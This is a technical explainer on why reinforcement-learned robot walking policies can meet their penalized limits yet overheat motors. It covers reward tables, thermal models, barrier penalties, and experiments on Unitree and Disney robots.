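# Learned robot policies that meet their penalized limits while overheating, striking, slipping or wearing out the hardware

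## What a learned robot policy is told about its hardware, and what it is not told

Neural networks trained by trial and error in a simulator control many walking robots and a growing number of robot hands and arms. Such a network, called a policy, takes in sensor readings and puts out joint commands many times a second. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a program scores each moment of simulated behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the network to raise the total. To protect the machine, designers usually subtract an amount from the score, called a penalty, for each of a short list of unwanted quantities, such as high joint torque (the turning force at a joint), high joint speed or abrupt acceleration.

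The hardware's survival depends on more than that list. The robot shuts itself down if its motor windings exceed a certain temperature, its feet strike the ground with some force, and its gears wear. A policy can keep every penalized quantity within its limit and still overheat a motor or land hard enough to do damage. These failures come from unpenalized quantities, which affect the hardware but have no effect on training.

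### From simulator to motor current

Engineers build such a controller in three steps, according to Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They design the network, they generate varied situations for it to practise in, and then they write reward terms and tune the weight of each until the robot respects its torque and velocity limits and moves naturally. The last step often takes months, because there are often more than ten terms and no obvious way to set their relative weights. (Kim and colleagues would rather state many of the limits as explicit constraints, an approach known as constrained reinforcement learning.) In mathematical terms the engineers have set up an optimization problem: find the network parameters that maximize the expected value of

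Σₜ γᵗ · Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(t),

where rᵢ is a reward term, wᵢ is its weight (negative for a penalty) and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joint motors, in the Isaac Gym simulator. The simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once on rough ground, slopes, stairs and obstacles. The training program loads each copy with up to 5 kg, shifts its centre of mass by up to 5 cm and pushes it with a persistent force of up to 30 N along each axis. This variation, called domain randomization, keeps the policy from relying on one exact version of the physics, which the real robot would not match.

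Most studies of this kind adjust the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the simulated robots try actions sampled from it. A second network, the critic, estimates how much more reward a robot will collect from its current situation. PPO makes an action more probable in similar situations if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable if it leads to less. It limits how far the probabilities move in one update to keep training stable. This cycle repeats thousands of times. With a common discount factor of γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than one per cent of an immediate one.

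The network does not command torque directly. Fifty times a second it puts out twelve angle offsets, which shift the joints' target positions away from a default stance. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns each target into a torque, two hundred times a second:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed.

The first part behaves like a spring and the second like a damper. Wan and colleagues set Kp to 40 and Kd to 1, so a motionless joint that is 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) short of its target receives 4 N m of torque. A joint under load never quite reaches its target, because without a gap there would be no torque to hold the load.

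Once training ends, engineers copy the network onto the real robot. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a closely related A1 study, the PD controller produces a joint torque in the simulator and a motor current on the real robot. The current heats the motor's copper windings in proportion to the square of the current, and so roughly to the square of the torque. An ordinary simulator does not model this effect, called Joule heating.

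### One reward table, term by term

Wan and colleagues first train a "nominal policy," an ordinary walking controller that is their starting point. Its reward has eleven terms.

| Reward term | What it responds to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | Closeness to the commanded forward and sideways speed | +1.0 |
| Angular velocity tracking | Closeness to the commanded turning rate | +0.5 |
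| Vertical velocity | Bouncing of the body, squared | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | Rocking of the body, squared | −0.05 |
| Orientation | Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 |
| Joint accelerations | Squared acceleration, summed over the joints | −0.00000025 |
| Termination | An early end to the episode | −200 |
| Body height | Squared distance from a height of 0.38 m | −1.0 |
| Foot clearance | Feet that travel at the wrong height | −0.01 |
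| Action rate | Squared change from one command to the next | −0.01 |
| Smoothness | Squared change in that change | −0.01 |

Two terms reward task performance. Most of the others concern posture and jerkiness, and only the joint-acceleration term concerns the joints as hardware. No term includes torque, power, motor temperature or contact force, and the foot-clearance term accounts for slip only indirectly, if at all.

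The smoothness terms restrain only changes. A constant command incurs no action-rate penalty however large the torque behind it, and a leg holding a heavy load motionless has zero joint acceleration. So none of the eleven terms directly penalizes sustained torque, which is what heats a motor. On the real A1 with a 3 kg payload, this nominal policy overheated a motor in about five minutes.

Some groups do penalize the joints' workload. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison (baseline) policy for their Unitree Go2 quadruped without their new reward, but with penalties on joint power and on how unevenly the joints share it. The table above is a real and recent example, but other researchers' tables differ.

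### Equal reward, unequal heat

A velocity command sets three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The robot has twelve joints, so many different gaits can satisfy the command. Training favours the gait that earns more reward, however small the difference, and doesn't distinguish between gaits that earn the same reward. In both cases, it makes no difference if one gait runs a motor far hotter.

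A penalty for exceeding a torque limit can miss large differences in motor heating. Suppose a leg carries 60 N, about what each of two legs bears when a 12 kg robot trots. The torque at the knee equals this force times the lever arm, the horizontal distance between the knee and the line of the force. With the leg fairly straight, the lever arm is 0.05 m and the torque is 3 N m. With the leg bent further, the lever arm is 0.10 m and the torque is 6 N m. Both torques are well below a limit of 20 N m, but heating is proportional to the square of torque, so the bent knee heats its motor four times as fast.

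If the thigh and shank are each 0.2 m long and the foot stays under the hip, the hip is about 0.387 m high in the first posture and 0.346 m in the second. Treating hip height as body height, the body-height term in the table lowers the second posture's score by about 0.001 relative to the first. The tracking term has the form exp(−error²/0.25), so a robot that misses its commanded speed by 10 cm/s can offset that loss by reducing the error by about 1.5 mm/s. If the deeper bend happens to steady the robot enough to reduce the error by more than that, the posture that produces four times the heat gets the higher score.

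A torque limit does not prevent this, because both torques are below it. Heating depends on the root-mean-square (RMS) torque, which is the square root of the time-averaged squared torque. A joint that holds a steady 6.3 N m heats as much as one that spends a tenth of its time at 20 N m and the rest at zero, yet its torque stays below a third of the limit.

Qian and colleagues found something close to the invented leg when they investigated why a policy with an added temperature reward ran cooler than their baseline. In simulation, they hung a 4 kg load on one side of the robot and commanded it to move at 1 m/s. Both policies produced similar peak vertical force and average vertical impulse on the ground, but the temperature-aware policy used substantially lower peak and RMS joint torques. Under that policy, the robot carried its body higher and more steeply pitched, and the researchers calculated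 that the changed leg geometry yielded more vertical force from the same joint torque. The robot also stepped more often, so posture was not the only difference. The baseline could evidently have supported the load with less torque, but nothing in its reward favoured doing so.

### Four ways a quantity goes missing

The simplest reason a quantity is left out of training is that the simulator does not model it. The simulators commonly used for this training compute how rigid bodies move and collide. Isaac Gym had no thermal model, so Wan and colleagues had to build one for the A1 and attach it. Penalties for temperature or gear wear cannot be computed until someone adds a model of them. But a simulator has to compute contact force to make the robot walk at all, so if a reward table omits it, the designers chose to leave it out.

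Some quantities change too slowly for a policy to learn much from them in training. Qian and colleagues train in episodes of 20 seconds. Ségas and colleagues estimate that an extra 10 W of heat in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree in that time. If the same gait continued indefinitely, the motor would settle at a temperature roughly twenty degrees higher. Even if the simulator models temperature, then, a temperature penalty barely distinguishes a gait that will overheat the motor from one that will not. The motor's temperature at the start of the episode affects the penalty far more than the choice of gait does.

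A sum or an average can also hide an overheating joint. A Go2 shuts down when any one of its motors reaches about 86 °C, so, as Ségas and colleagues point out, the hottest joint determines how long the robot walks, while an energy penalty acts on the total. Suppose four motors each carry 3 N m, so that their squared torques sum to 36. If one carries 5 N m and the other three carry 1 N m each, the sum is only 28. A penalty on summed squared torque is therefore lower for the second arrangement, even though one motor heats nearly three times as fast as any motor in the first. Penalizing unevenness instead can also fail, since a policy can even out the load by heating the cool joints. Averages over time can hide brief spikes in force. In steady walking, the vertical force on the feet must average out to the robot's weight however hard each landing is, so the average doesn't show how hard the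 robot lands.

Finally, designers may penalize a proxy for the quantity they want to limit. Mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed, is a natural proxy for heat, but it fails when the invented leg stands still, because the power is then zero while 6 N m of holding torque keeps heating the winding. Ségas and colleagues describe their baseline's two power terms as proxies for heat. They report, without giving figures, that strengthening these terms worked less well than penalizing squared torque. They also report that the group whose power-sharing term they adopted still had to slow its robot in summer trials to keep the front-leg motors from overheating.

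These causes can combine, as they do for temperature. Most simulators leave it out, it changes slowly, its effect depends on the hottest point, and training usually represents it by a proxy, if at all.

### The general argument about omitted variables

In *Of myths and moonshine*, part of an online discussion of the risks of AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

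Optimizing an objective that ignores a variable can push that variable to an extreme. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a model in which the world has L attributes and a person would like more of each. A constraint that tightens as any attribute increases forces trade-offs, as a fixed budget would. The robot's objective rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would loosen the constraint, and the robot could use the slack to increase an attribute that its objective includes. This would raise the objective, so the state could not have been final.

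A second theorem gives conditions under which this is harmful. Loosely, if moving the world too far in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum, then complete optimization leaves the person arbitrarily badly off.

The first theorem would predict that a walking robot whose reward omits the coolness of the knee motor will run that motor as hot as physics allows, but the theorem's assumptions only partly fit. It assumes that letting the motor get hotter always allows a gain in something the reward counts. Some heat brings no such gain. For example, a deeply bent knee may track the command no better than a straighter one, and in that case the outcome is arbitrary and optimization does not push it to the extreme. The theorem also assumes that optimization runs to completion, whereas PPO stops after a set number of rounds and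 may settle on a merely decent gait. Motors also have a maximum torque, which limits how fast they can heat.

An example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, shows how much the lower limit on an omitted feature matters. Let true value be x + y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither variable below zero, and let the optimizer maximize only x. It ends near x = 4.25, y = 0. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises slightly from 4 if it is (2, 2), because y cannot fall below zero. Neth proposes a condition for such a loss that he finds more plausible than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state that minimizes it is worse than today's. A walking robot seems to satisfy this condition, because no improvement in speed tracking makes up for shutting down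 halfway along its route.

A different objection starts from the kind of target involved. It is "not immediately obvious" that Russell's claim holds, says the Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, when the objective asks for an ordinary value and not for as much as possible. Velocity commands are of this kind, since nobody rewards the robot for going infinitely fast. But the post goes on to give a reason why ordinary targets are not automatically safe. The expected squared error around a target c splits in two:

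E[(v − c)²] = Var(v) + (E[v] − c)².

Once the average speed is right, the optimizer can still increase the tracking reward in the table by making the speed steadier. If that requires the legs to be stiffer and work harder, it puts more strain on the motors. For small errors, the remaining gain shrinks with the square of the error, so the incentive is weak near the target, but the example above showed that a weak incentive is enough when nothing opposes it.

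Including every relevant quantity in the objective is not always enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which some objectives that respond to every attribute a person cares about still lead to catastrophe as optimization power grows without bound. It does not show that training would arrive at such an objective. A milder and familiar example in robotics is summed squared torque, which includes all twelve motors but can still favour an arrangement that overheats one of them.

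Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either having the robot hold the omitted attributes fixed or having the designer revise the objective periodically as the situation changes. Reward engineers already do something like the second when they spend months adjusting weights. Neth objects that the remedy requires a way to measure what was left out, and some hardware quantities are much easier to measure than others. The A1 has temperature sensors in its motors, so an overheating gait shows up on the first long walk, whereas there is no comparable early measurement of wear inside a gearbox.

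### When the omitted quantity falls too

Leaving a quantity unpenalized does not always make it rise. Many of these quantities are physically linked, so penalizing one often lowers others. Heat increases with the square of torque, so a squared-torque penalty reduces heat even though it does not include temperature. Conversely, a temperature-based reward lowered peak and RMS torque in Qian and colleagues' simulation.

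Ségas and colleagues trained a strengthened baseline with an extra squared-torque penalty of weight −0.0003. With that weight in the reward table above, the invented leg's torque penalty is 0.0108 per step with the knee bent and 0.0027 with it straighter. The bent posture would then have to improve speed tracking by about 13 mm/s to get the higher total reward, up from 1.5 mm/s before. This discourages the bent posture substantially, but a large enough tracking gain can still outweigh the penalty. The penalty is also hard to strengthen, because −0.0003 was the largest weight at which the policies still learned to walk on all the training terrains.

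The physics is a reason to expect correlated quantities to fall together, though the optimization argument suggests that some of them won't. Neither is enough to predict which will happen for a given robot, reward and quantity, or whether a reduction will be large enough to keep a motor below its shutdown temperature.

### Four questions to put to the evidence

Because both outcomes are possible, a report of damaged or overheated hardware can mean quite different things. Four questions separate them:

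1. Which quantities did training penalize or limit?
2. Does the source report that the policy actually stayed within those limits?
3. Which other quantity did the researchers measure, and was it on a real robot or in simulation?
4. What did they compare it with?

Wan and colleagues trained their nominal policy with penalties on joint acceleration and jerky commands, but with no torque limit in the reward. They measured motor temperature on a real A1 and compared the nominal policy with versions that respond to temperature. The comparison is good evidence that leaving heat out of the reward can end a walk early. Because the nominal policy had no torque limit to meet, the comparison doesn't show that a policy can respect such a limit and still overheat. That stronger claim needs an answer to the second question.

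The fourth question matters because a motor reaching 60 °C under one policy shows little unless another policy carried the same load at the same speed and kept the motor cooler. Even matched runs can be uneven. Qian and colleagues, who tested their robot outdoors, could not start both policies from the same motor temperatures.

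## Motor overheating and penalties that use measured temperature

Heat is one of the easier omitted quantities to study, because many robot motors report their own temperature and the basic physics fits on one line. A current I in a winding of resistance R produces I²R watts of Joule heating, roughly in proportion to the squared torque. The motor loses heat to its surroundings faster the hotter it is compared with them. Together these two effects make up the first-order thermal model:

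dT/dt = −α(T − T_amb) + βτ²

Here T is the motor's temperature, τ is its torque and T_amb is the ambient temperature. Engineers fit the constants α (how readily the motor sheds heat) and β (how strongly torque heats it) to recorded data.

In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to an 89 cm, 15 kg walking robot that Disney built to look like its animated snowman. The robot's large head sits on a slim neck with room only for small motors, and a fabric costume covers the whole robot. In early experiments, the neck motors often overheated. Fitting the model to 20 minutes of recordings gave α = 0.038, β = 0.377 and T_amb = 43.94 °C. The fitted T_amb is well above room temperature, presumably because the costume traps warm air around the motor. On a separate ten-minute recording, the model's predictions were off by 1.87 °C on average.

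If the torque stays constant, the motor warms until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Setting dT/dt to zero gives the temperature at which it settles:

T_settled = T_amb + (β/α)τ² = 43.94 + 9.92τ²

The researchers set a maximum of 80 °C. The motor settles at that temperature when τ² = 36.06/9.92 = 3.63, a torque of about 1.9 N m. If it holds more torque than that, it eventually passes 80 °C. At 2.4 N m, a quarter more, it settles at about 101 °C. When the torque varies quickly, τ in this formula is the RMS torque.

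### Why a torque limit does not cap the temperature

A torque limit of 1.9 N m would protect Olaf's neck by keeping the motor from ever settling above 80 °C. But it would also rule out brief, harmless bursts of higher torque, which the motor may need to move a heavy head quickly. A limit based on the strength of the gears or the motor's maximum torque is likely to be higher than 1.9 N m.

Suppose the torque limit is 5 N m (an invented figure), and the motor starts at 44 °C and holds exactly that torque, never exceeding the limit. The paper gives no unit for α, but if α is a rate per second, which fits how fast the real neck heats, the motor passes 80 °C after about four seconds. Its temperature would eventually settle at about 290 °C, but the motor would presumably burn out first.

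Torque limits in real training setups also leave out how long a load lasts. *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoid robots to carry loads, open doors and pull carts. During training, a program pushes and pulls on the simulated robot's hands. It first calculates how large a force each arm can resist while every joint supports the arm's weight and stays within its torque limit. This check is useful, particularly for the weak wrists of the Unitree G1 humanoid. Under large forces, the policy trained with it had an upper-body tracking error of 0.36, compared with 0.61 without it. But because the calculation does not include time, it allows a load that would overheat the wrist in ten minutes.

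### From a temperature limit to a limit on heating

Müller and colleagues penalize the rate of heating, and the rate they allow falls as the motor gets closer to its limit. They penalize the rate because the policy would learn little from a penalty for every moment above 80 °C, since temperature changes much more slowly than the robot moves. They derive this barrier penalty from a control barrier function, a tool from control theory for keeping a system inside a safe region.

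The derivation starts from the margin, the number of degrees left before the limit:

h = T_max − T, which must satisfy h ≥ 0.

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. With a positive constant γ_T, that requirement is

dh/dt ≥ −γ_T h, or equivalently dh/dt + γ_T h ≥ 0.

Since T_max is fixed, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so dh/dt = −dT/dt. Substituting this gives

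−dT/dt + γ_T(T_max − T) ≥ 0, or dT/dt ≤ γ_T(T_max − T).

The maximum permitted heating rate is proportional to the margin between the motor's temperature and its limit. If the motor always heats at this maximum rate, the margin decays as e^(−γ_T t), so the temperature approaches the limit without crossing it. At the limit, the motor may not heat further, and above it, the motor has to cool.

The rate of heating depends on the torque at that moment, so a change in behaviour changes the penalty immediately. The training program computes dT/dt from the thermal model, and if the left-hand side of the condition is negative, it subtracts twice the shortfall from the reward. On the real robot, the policy receives temperature readings from the motors.

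The value of γ_T follows from how fast an idle motor can cool. Müller and colleagues clip the temperatures that the policy receives, and those in the reward, to between 70 °C and 85 °C, so that training has to cover only a narrow range. At 85 °C, the condition demands cooling at a rate of at least 5γ_T. The fastest possible cooling occurs at zero torque:

dT/dt = −0.038 × (85 − 43.94) = −1.56

So 5γ_T can be at most 1.56, which limits γ_T to 0.312, the value they use. With γ_T = 0.5, the motor would have to cool by 2.5 °C per second, and the policy would be penalized even with the motor off. A much smaller value would be feasible but would restrict the motor too early. At γ_T = 0.1, a motor at 70 °C could produce about 2.3 N m before the penalty began, compared with 3.3 N m at γ_T = 0.312.

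Substituting the thermal model into the condition shows how the permitted torque falls as the motor warms. These figures are calculated from the fitted constants, again assuming that time is in seconds.

| Motor temperature | Fastest permitted heating | Highest torque without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | +3.12 °C per second | 3.3 N m |
| 75 °C | +1.56 °C per second | 2.7 N m |
| 80 °C | 0 | 1.9 N m |
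| 85 °C | −1.56 °C per second | 0 |

Because this is still only a penalty, a policy can exceed the permitted rate if it gains more reward elsewhere than the penalty takes away.

### Olaf's neck with and without the thermal penalty

Müller and colleagues trained one policy with the thermal penalty and one without. They tested both on the real robot by having Olaf look upward and slowly turn his head from side to side. Without the thermal penalty, the motor that pitches the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test to protect the motor.

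The reward already penalized squared joint torque, but this made little difference. The published weights suggest that the penalty was too small compared with the reward for matching the animation. Holding 3 N m with a neck motor reduces the reward by 0.009 points per step, and easing off to 1.9 N m regains about 0.005. If the neck is exactly on target, straying by two thirds of a degree loses that same 0.005. The thermal penalty is much larger. At 80 °C, holding 3 N m reduces the reward by about 4 points per step, and the policy could accept as much as 18 degrees of error to avoid that.

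In practice, the policy with the thermal penalty gave up far less. It used less torque well before the motor got close to 80 °C, and its tracking was only slightly worse. Near the limit, it moved the head toward a more horizontal position, which took extra torque at first but less to hold afterwards. In a separate test, the robot repeated the motion for an hour, and the temperature levelled off. Over the last minute, the motor averaged 77.3 °C, which corresponds to an RMS torque of about 1.8 N m in the fitted model, and the joints were off target by 0.14 radian (8 degrees) on average.

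This is good evidence that a torque penalty can leave a motor unprotected, because the researchers measured temperature on the hardware and the two policies performed the same motion and differed in one reward term. It does not quite show a policy that overheats a motor while staying within its limits, because the torque penalty has no threshold. The penalty reduces the reward at every level of torque, and the designers gave it a low weight.

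### A taller stance on the Unitree A1

Qian and colleagues applied the same barrier penalty to all twelve leg motors of the A1. The motors sit close together and warm one another, so the researchers modelled them as part of a network of fourteen nodes (twelve motors, the onboard computer and the surrounding air) with heat flowing between neighbours. The model uses the RMS torque over each update interval because torque changes much faster than temperature. They set the limit at 60 °C and γ_T at 0.35, and started many of the simulated robots with motors near or above the limit so that the policy would train with hot motors. Their baseline had no temperature penalty.

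They then loaded a real A1 with 3 kg and had it walk on flat ground at 1 m/s. Under the baseline policy, the front-left knee motor overheated and the robot stopped after about 7 minutes. Under the temperature-aware policy, it walked for more than 26 minutes (the abstract gives 27) with every motor below 60 °C. It stopped because the battery ran out, so the motors might have lasted longer.

The exact ratio is unreliable because the two runs began at different motor temperatures. The baseline had no torque term in its reward, and Qian and colleagues do not report whether it stayed within any torque limit. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when training ignores heat, but not whether a torque limit would have helped.

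In the simulated test with a 4 kg side load, the robot stood taller and stepped more often while its feet pushed on the ground about as hard as before, which may explain the cooler motors. To support this explanation, Qian and colleagues compared the two policies' Jacobians, matrices that relate the joints to the feet, at three moments while a leg was on the ground. The vertical entries were consistently larger under the temperature-aware policy, which they interpret as more upward force per unit of torque. That interpretation holds if the matrix converts torque into force. But a Jacobian more commonly converts joint speed into foot speed, in which case a larger entry means a longer lever arm and more torque for the same force. The paper does not specify which convention it uses. The lower peak and RMS torques in the simulation don't depend on the convention, but the explanation of how the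 posture produced them does.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their policy, which has a cooler gait, adopts cautious postures even when the motors are cold. This limits its mobility and makes it worse on steep slopes and stairs. They trained it on nearly flat ground.

### A second network for hot motors

Wan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Qian's, set out to remove that caution when it serves no purpose. Their argument is that agile walking and heat-saving walking are different styles, and that one network has trouble learning both. They freeze the nominal policy described earlier and train a second network, called a residual policy, to correct it. The angle sent to each joint is the sum of three parts:

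target angle = default angle + nominal action + residual action

Only the residual policy receives the motor temperatures. It also receives the nominal policy's internal summary of the terrain, so it can account for whether the robot is on stairs. A penalty on the squared size of the correction pushes the correction toward zero, and the original walking rewards still apply.

The thermal part of the reward differs from the barrier penalty. It multiplies each motor's rate of heating by a factor that grows with temperature:

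R_th = −1000 × Σᵢ (dTᵢ/dt) × exp(−0.35 × (60 − Tᵢ))

The factor is about 0.00003 at 30 °C, 0.03 at 50 °C and 1 at 60 °C, so heating a cold motor costs almost nothing. Cooling a hot one earns points. (The equation as printed contains a minimum that would hold the factor at 1 everywhere below 60 °C. This conflicts with the paper's own description of a penalty that is almost zero at low temperatures and climbs steeply from about 50 °C, so the version here follows the description.)

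Wan and colleagues compared the result with the nominal policy alone and with a single network that receives temperatures and the same thermal reward. When they fine-tuned the single network on difficult terrain, it ended up standing still. They attribute this to the mismatch between the two walking styles, but another reason may be that a robot can avoid much of the heat of climbing by standing still. To get a usable baseline, they fine-tuned the network on nearly flat ground instead, which puts it at a disadvantage in the terrain tests.

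In simulation, 4,096 robots walked on flat ground for 800 seconds under each policy, starting with motors at 20 °C. The nominal policy followed commands closely, but many of its robots exceeded 60 °C. The single network ran cooler but followed commands less consistently. The residual policy followed commands nearly as well as the nominal policy, and most of its robots peaked just under the limit. A test with sudden changes in commanded speed showed that the residual policy altered the nominal behaviour mainly when the motors were hot, as intended. It responded almost exactly like the nominal policy at 30 °C but was slower and less steady at 58 °C.

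The simulated stairs and slopes show how the residual policy keeps hot motors under the limit. Each robot carried 3 kg and had to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s, up 10 cm steps or a 20-degree slope. With the motors at 30 °C or 50 °C, the nominal policy succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. The residual policy did about as well at 30 °C and was slightly slower and less successful at 50 °C. When the motors started at 58 °C, about 70 per cent of the nominal policy's trials went over the limit, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for the residual policy. (The paper credits the 70 per cent to the single network in one sentence, but its other results fit only the nominal policy.)

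But the residual policy often avoided overheating by leaving the planned path. At 58 °C the robot drifted off course in about 70 per cent of the trials on stairs and 45 per cent of those on slopes. Wan and colleagues describe this as a change of heading to slow the rise in temperature, and prefer it to the behaviour of the single network, which often got stuck. Someone who needs the robot at the top of the stairs would still count the trial as a failure, even though the motor is safe. The thermal reward replaced some of the overheating with departures from the steering command, which were penalized less.

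In a milder outdoor test, a real A1 carrying 3 kg attempted a 650 m route over slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. Under the nominal policy, in the five-minute run mentioned earlier, the robot stopped before the halfway point because its front-left knee motor overheated and could no longer supply enough torque. With the single network, the motors stayed cool but the robot lost its balance going down stairs. With the residual policy, the robot finished in about 13 minutes, and no motor reached 50 °C. The residual policy's corrections grew as the motors warmed, most at the knees and at the hip joints that swing the legs forward and back.

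The outdoor comparison covers varied ground and includes two alternatives, but Wan and colleagues report no repeat runs. The motors also never became hot enough for the comparison to test whether the real robot would wander off course as the simulated robots did.

Both A1 methods respond to a motor's current temperature and how fast that temperature is changing. Ségas and colleagues instead penalize the temperature the motor would eventually settle at, and their policy needs no temperature readings.

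### Overheating in the field

Teams studying other problems have also reported trouble with motor heat. Their observations are less controlled than the experiments above, but they cover longer distances, faster running and other robots.

In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026), Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues wanted a robot to complete a 2.8 km course through the Japanese city of Tsukuba, including three sets of stairs. The Go2-W is a Go2 quadruped with powered wheels in place of feet. With the manufacturer's controller, it shut down in both October trials, after 36 and 26 minutes. In one trial, a rear hip motor reached 86 °C when the robot had covered 1.4 km.

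Their first learned policy, meant for rough terrain, also concentrated load and heat in a few joints, and they judged it unfit for long runs. Its reward included a penalty tied to the torque limits and another for uneven effort among the legs. Of all the field reports, this comes closest to describing a policy that satisfies a torque limit and still overheats, but the researchers don't report whether the policy stayed within the torque limits or how hot its motors became.

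They then trained a policy for flat ground, tripling the penalty on uneven effort, multiplying the penalty on jerky commands by five and removing the torque-limit penalty. They also changed the terrain, the friction and the policy's inputs. With the new policy, the robot rolls on its wheels but also lifts its feet in a cycle of about half a second. On an outdoor course at 28 °C, with a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the hottest motor reached 84 °C in 34 minutes under the manufacturer's controller, and the robot shut down. Under the flat-ground policy, the hottest motor levelled off near 60 °C, and the robot was still running when the test ended at 51 minutes.

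Its total squared torque was higher. The figures below are time averages per motor, in N² m², based on the robot's own torque estimates.

| Controller | Hip | Thigh | Calf | Wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 20.5 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 40.3 |
| Learned, flat ground | 7.8 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 46.3 |

The controller that shut the robot down had a summed squared torque about 13 per cent lower than the other's, so a penalty on that sum would have favoured it. These measurements show the same problem with sums as the earlier invented example with four motors.

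Matsuzawa and colleagues trace the hip load to the wheels, which cannot steer. As the robot rolls straight ahead, its weight gradually pushes the legs apart. Friction with the ground then keeps them from closing, so the hip motors work increasingly hard against the load. Lifting a foot lets the leg return to its place. The hip motors also sit inside the body, where they probably cool poorly, whereas the thigh and calf motors are exposed to the air. Under the learned policy, the calf motors had nearly the same average squared torque as the overheating hip motors but did not overheat. A torque penalty with equal weights on every joint would also miss this difference.

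In December, the robot completed the full course six times, using the rough-terrain policy only on the stairs, and its hottest motor peaked between 51 °C and 68 °C. The weather helped, since the air was 7–13 °C, compared with 25–27 °C in October. The outdoor comparison at 28 °C is therefore better evidence for the new gait. But the manufacturer does not publish how its controller works, so outsiders cannot tell which quantities it limits or whether it is a learned policy.

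*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 entered in the 100 m, 400 m and 1500 m races at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. In early practice, running heated the motors so quickly that the robot's overheating protection shut them off after about 50 m and the robot fell. The team then penalized squared torque at the hip-pitch joints, which were the hottest, and at the knees, ankles and hip-yaw joints to keep the load from shifting there. They also attached metal plates to conduct heat away and wrote a program that slows the robot when any motor's drive electronics exceed 120 °C.

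Even with all three measures, the hottest of these drivers went from 52 °C to 120 °C in 22.1 seconds during the 100 m sprint. The program began to slow the robot shortly before the finish, which the robot reached in 24.3 seconds. In the slower 1500 m, the peak was 119 °C. The team had accepted more heat in exchange for speed by setting the sprint policy's penalty on hip-pitch torque to a fifth of the long-distance policy's and weakening it further at top speed. The torque penalty may have helped a good deal, but the races can't show this because the team changed the hardware along with the policy. They did not run extensive comparisons on the robot because a fall could have damaged it, and they do not report compliance with a torque limit.

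Other humanoid projects mention overheating only as a limitation. *ASAP* (2025), a study of agile whole-body motions on the G1, reports that motors overheated and hardware failed during data collection, and that two robots ended up "broken to some extent". It does not separate heat damage from damage caused by hard landings or falls, so it is weak evidence about either. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), which describes a robot built for learned control, names heat protection as something that training should simulate.

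Better cooling is the alternative to gentler control. Honor's humanoid robot Lightning, which won a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, had a liquid-cooling system for its motors adapted from the company's smartphones, Scientific American reported. The pump moves more than four litres a minute, according to Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026). In the thermal model, such cooling raises α and leaves the heat from torque unchanged. Because that heat grows with the square of the torque, doubling the cooling raises the permissible torque by only about 40 per cent. With doubled cooling, Olaf's neck could hold 2.7 N m at 80 °C instead of 1.9.

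## Penalties on the temperature a gait is heading for

Ségas and colleagues estimate that warming one leg motor of a Unitree Go2 by one degree takes about 421 joules. An extra 10 W of heat therefore warms the motor by only about half a degree in a 20-second training episode, although it eventually leaves the motor roughly twenty degrees hotter.

The barrier penalty gives training a quicker signal by acting on the rate of heating, but that rate also depends on how warm the motor already is. The same gait heats a cold motor quickly but hardly heats one close to its steady temperature, so the penalty partly reflects the motor's temperature at the start of the episode.

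Ségas and colleagues instead penalize the steady-state temperature, the temperature at which the motor would settle if the current gait continued. This value doesn't depend on the motor's starting temperature, and it responds to a change in torque within one gait cycle. The training program calculates it from a thermal model. The policy receives no temperature readings in training or on the robot.

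### A thermal model of the Go2

The model is a network of thirteen nodes, one for each of the twelve leg motors and one for the body. A motor produces Joule heat, friction heat that grows with joint speed, and a constant 1.9 W even when idle. It loses heat to the air, faster when the robot is moving, and exchanges heat with neighbouring motors and the body. The model also includes the rise in winding resistance with temperature, which makes a hot motor produce more heat at the same torque.

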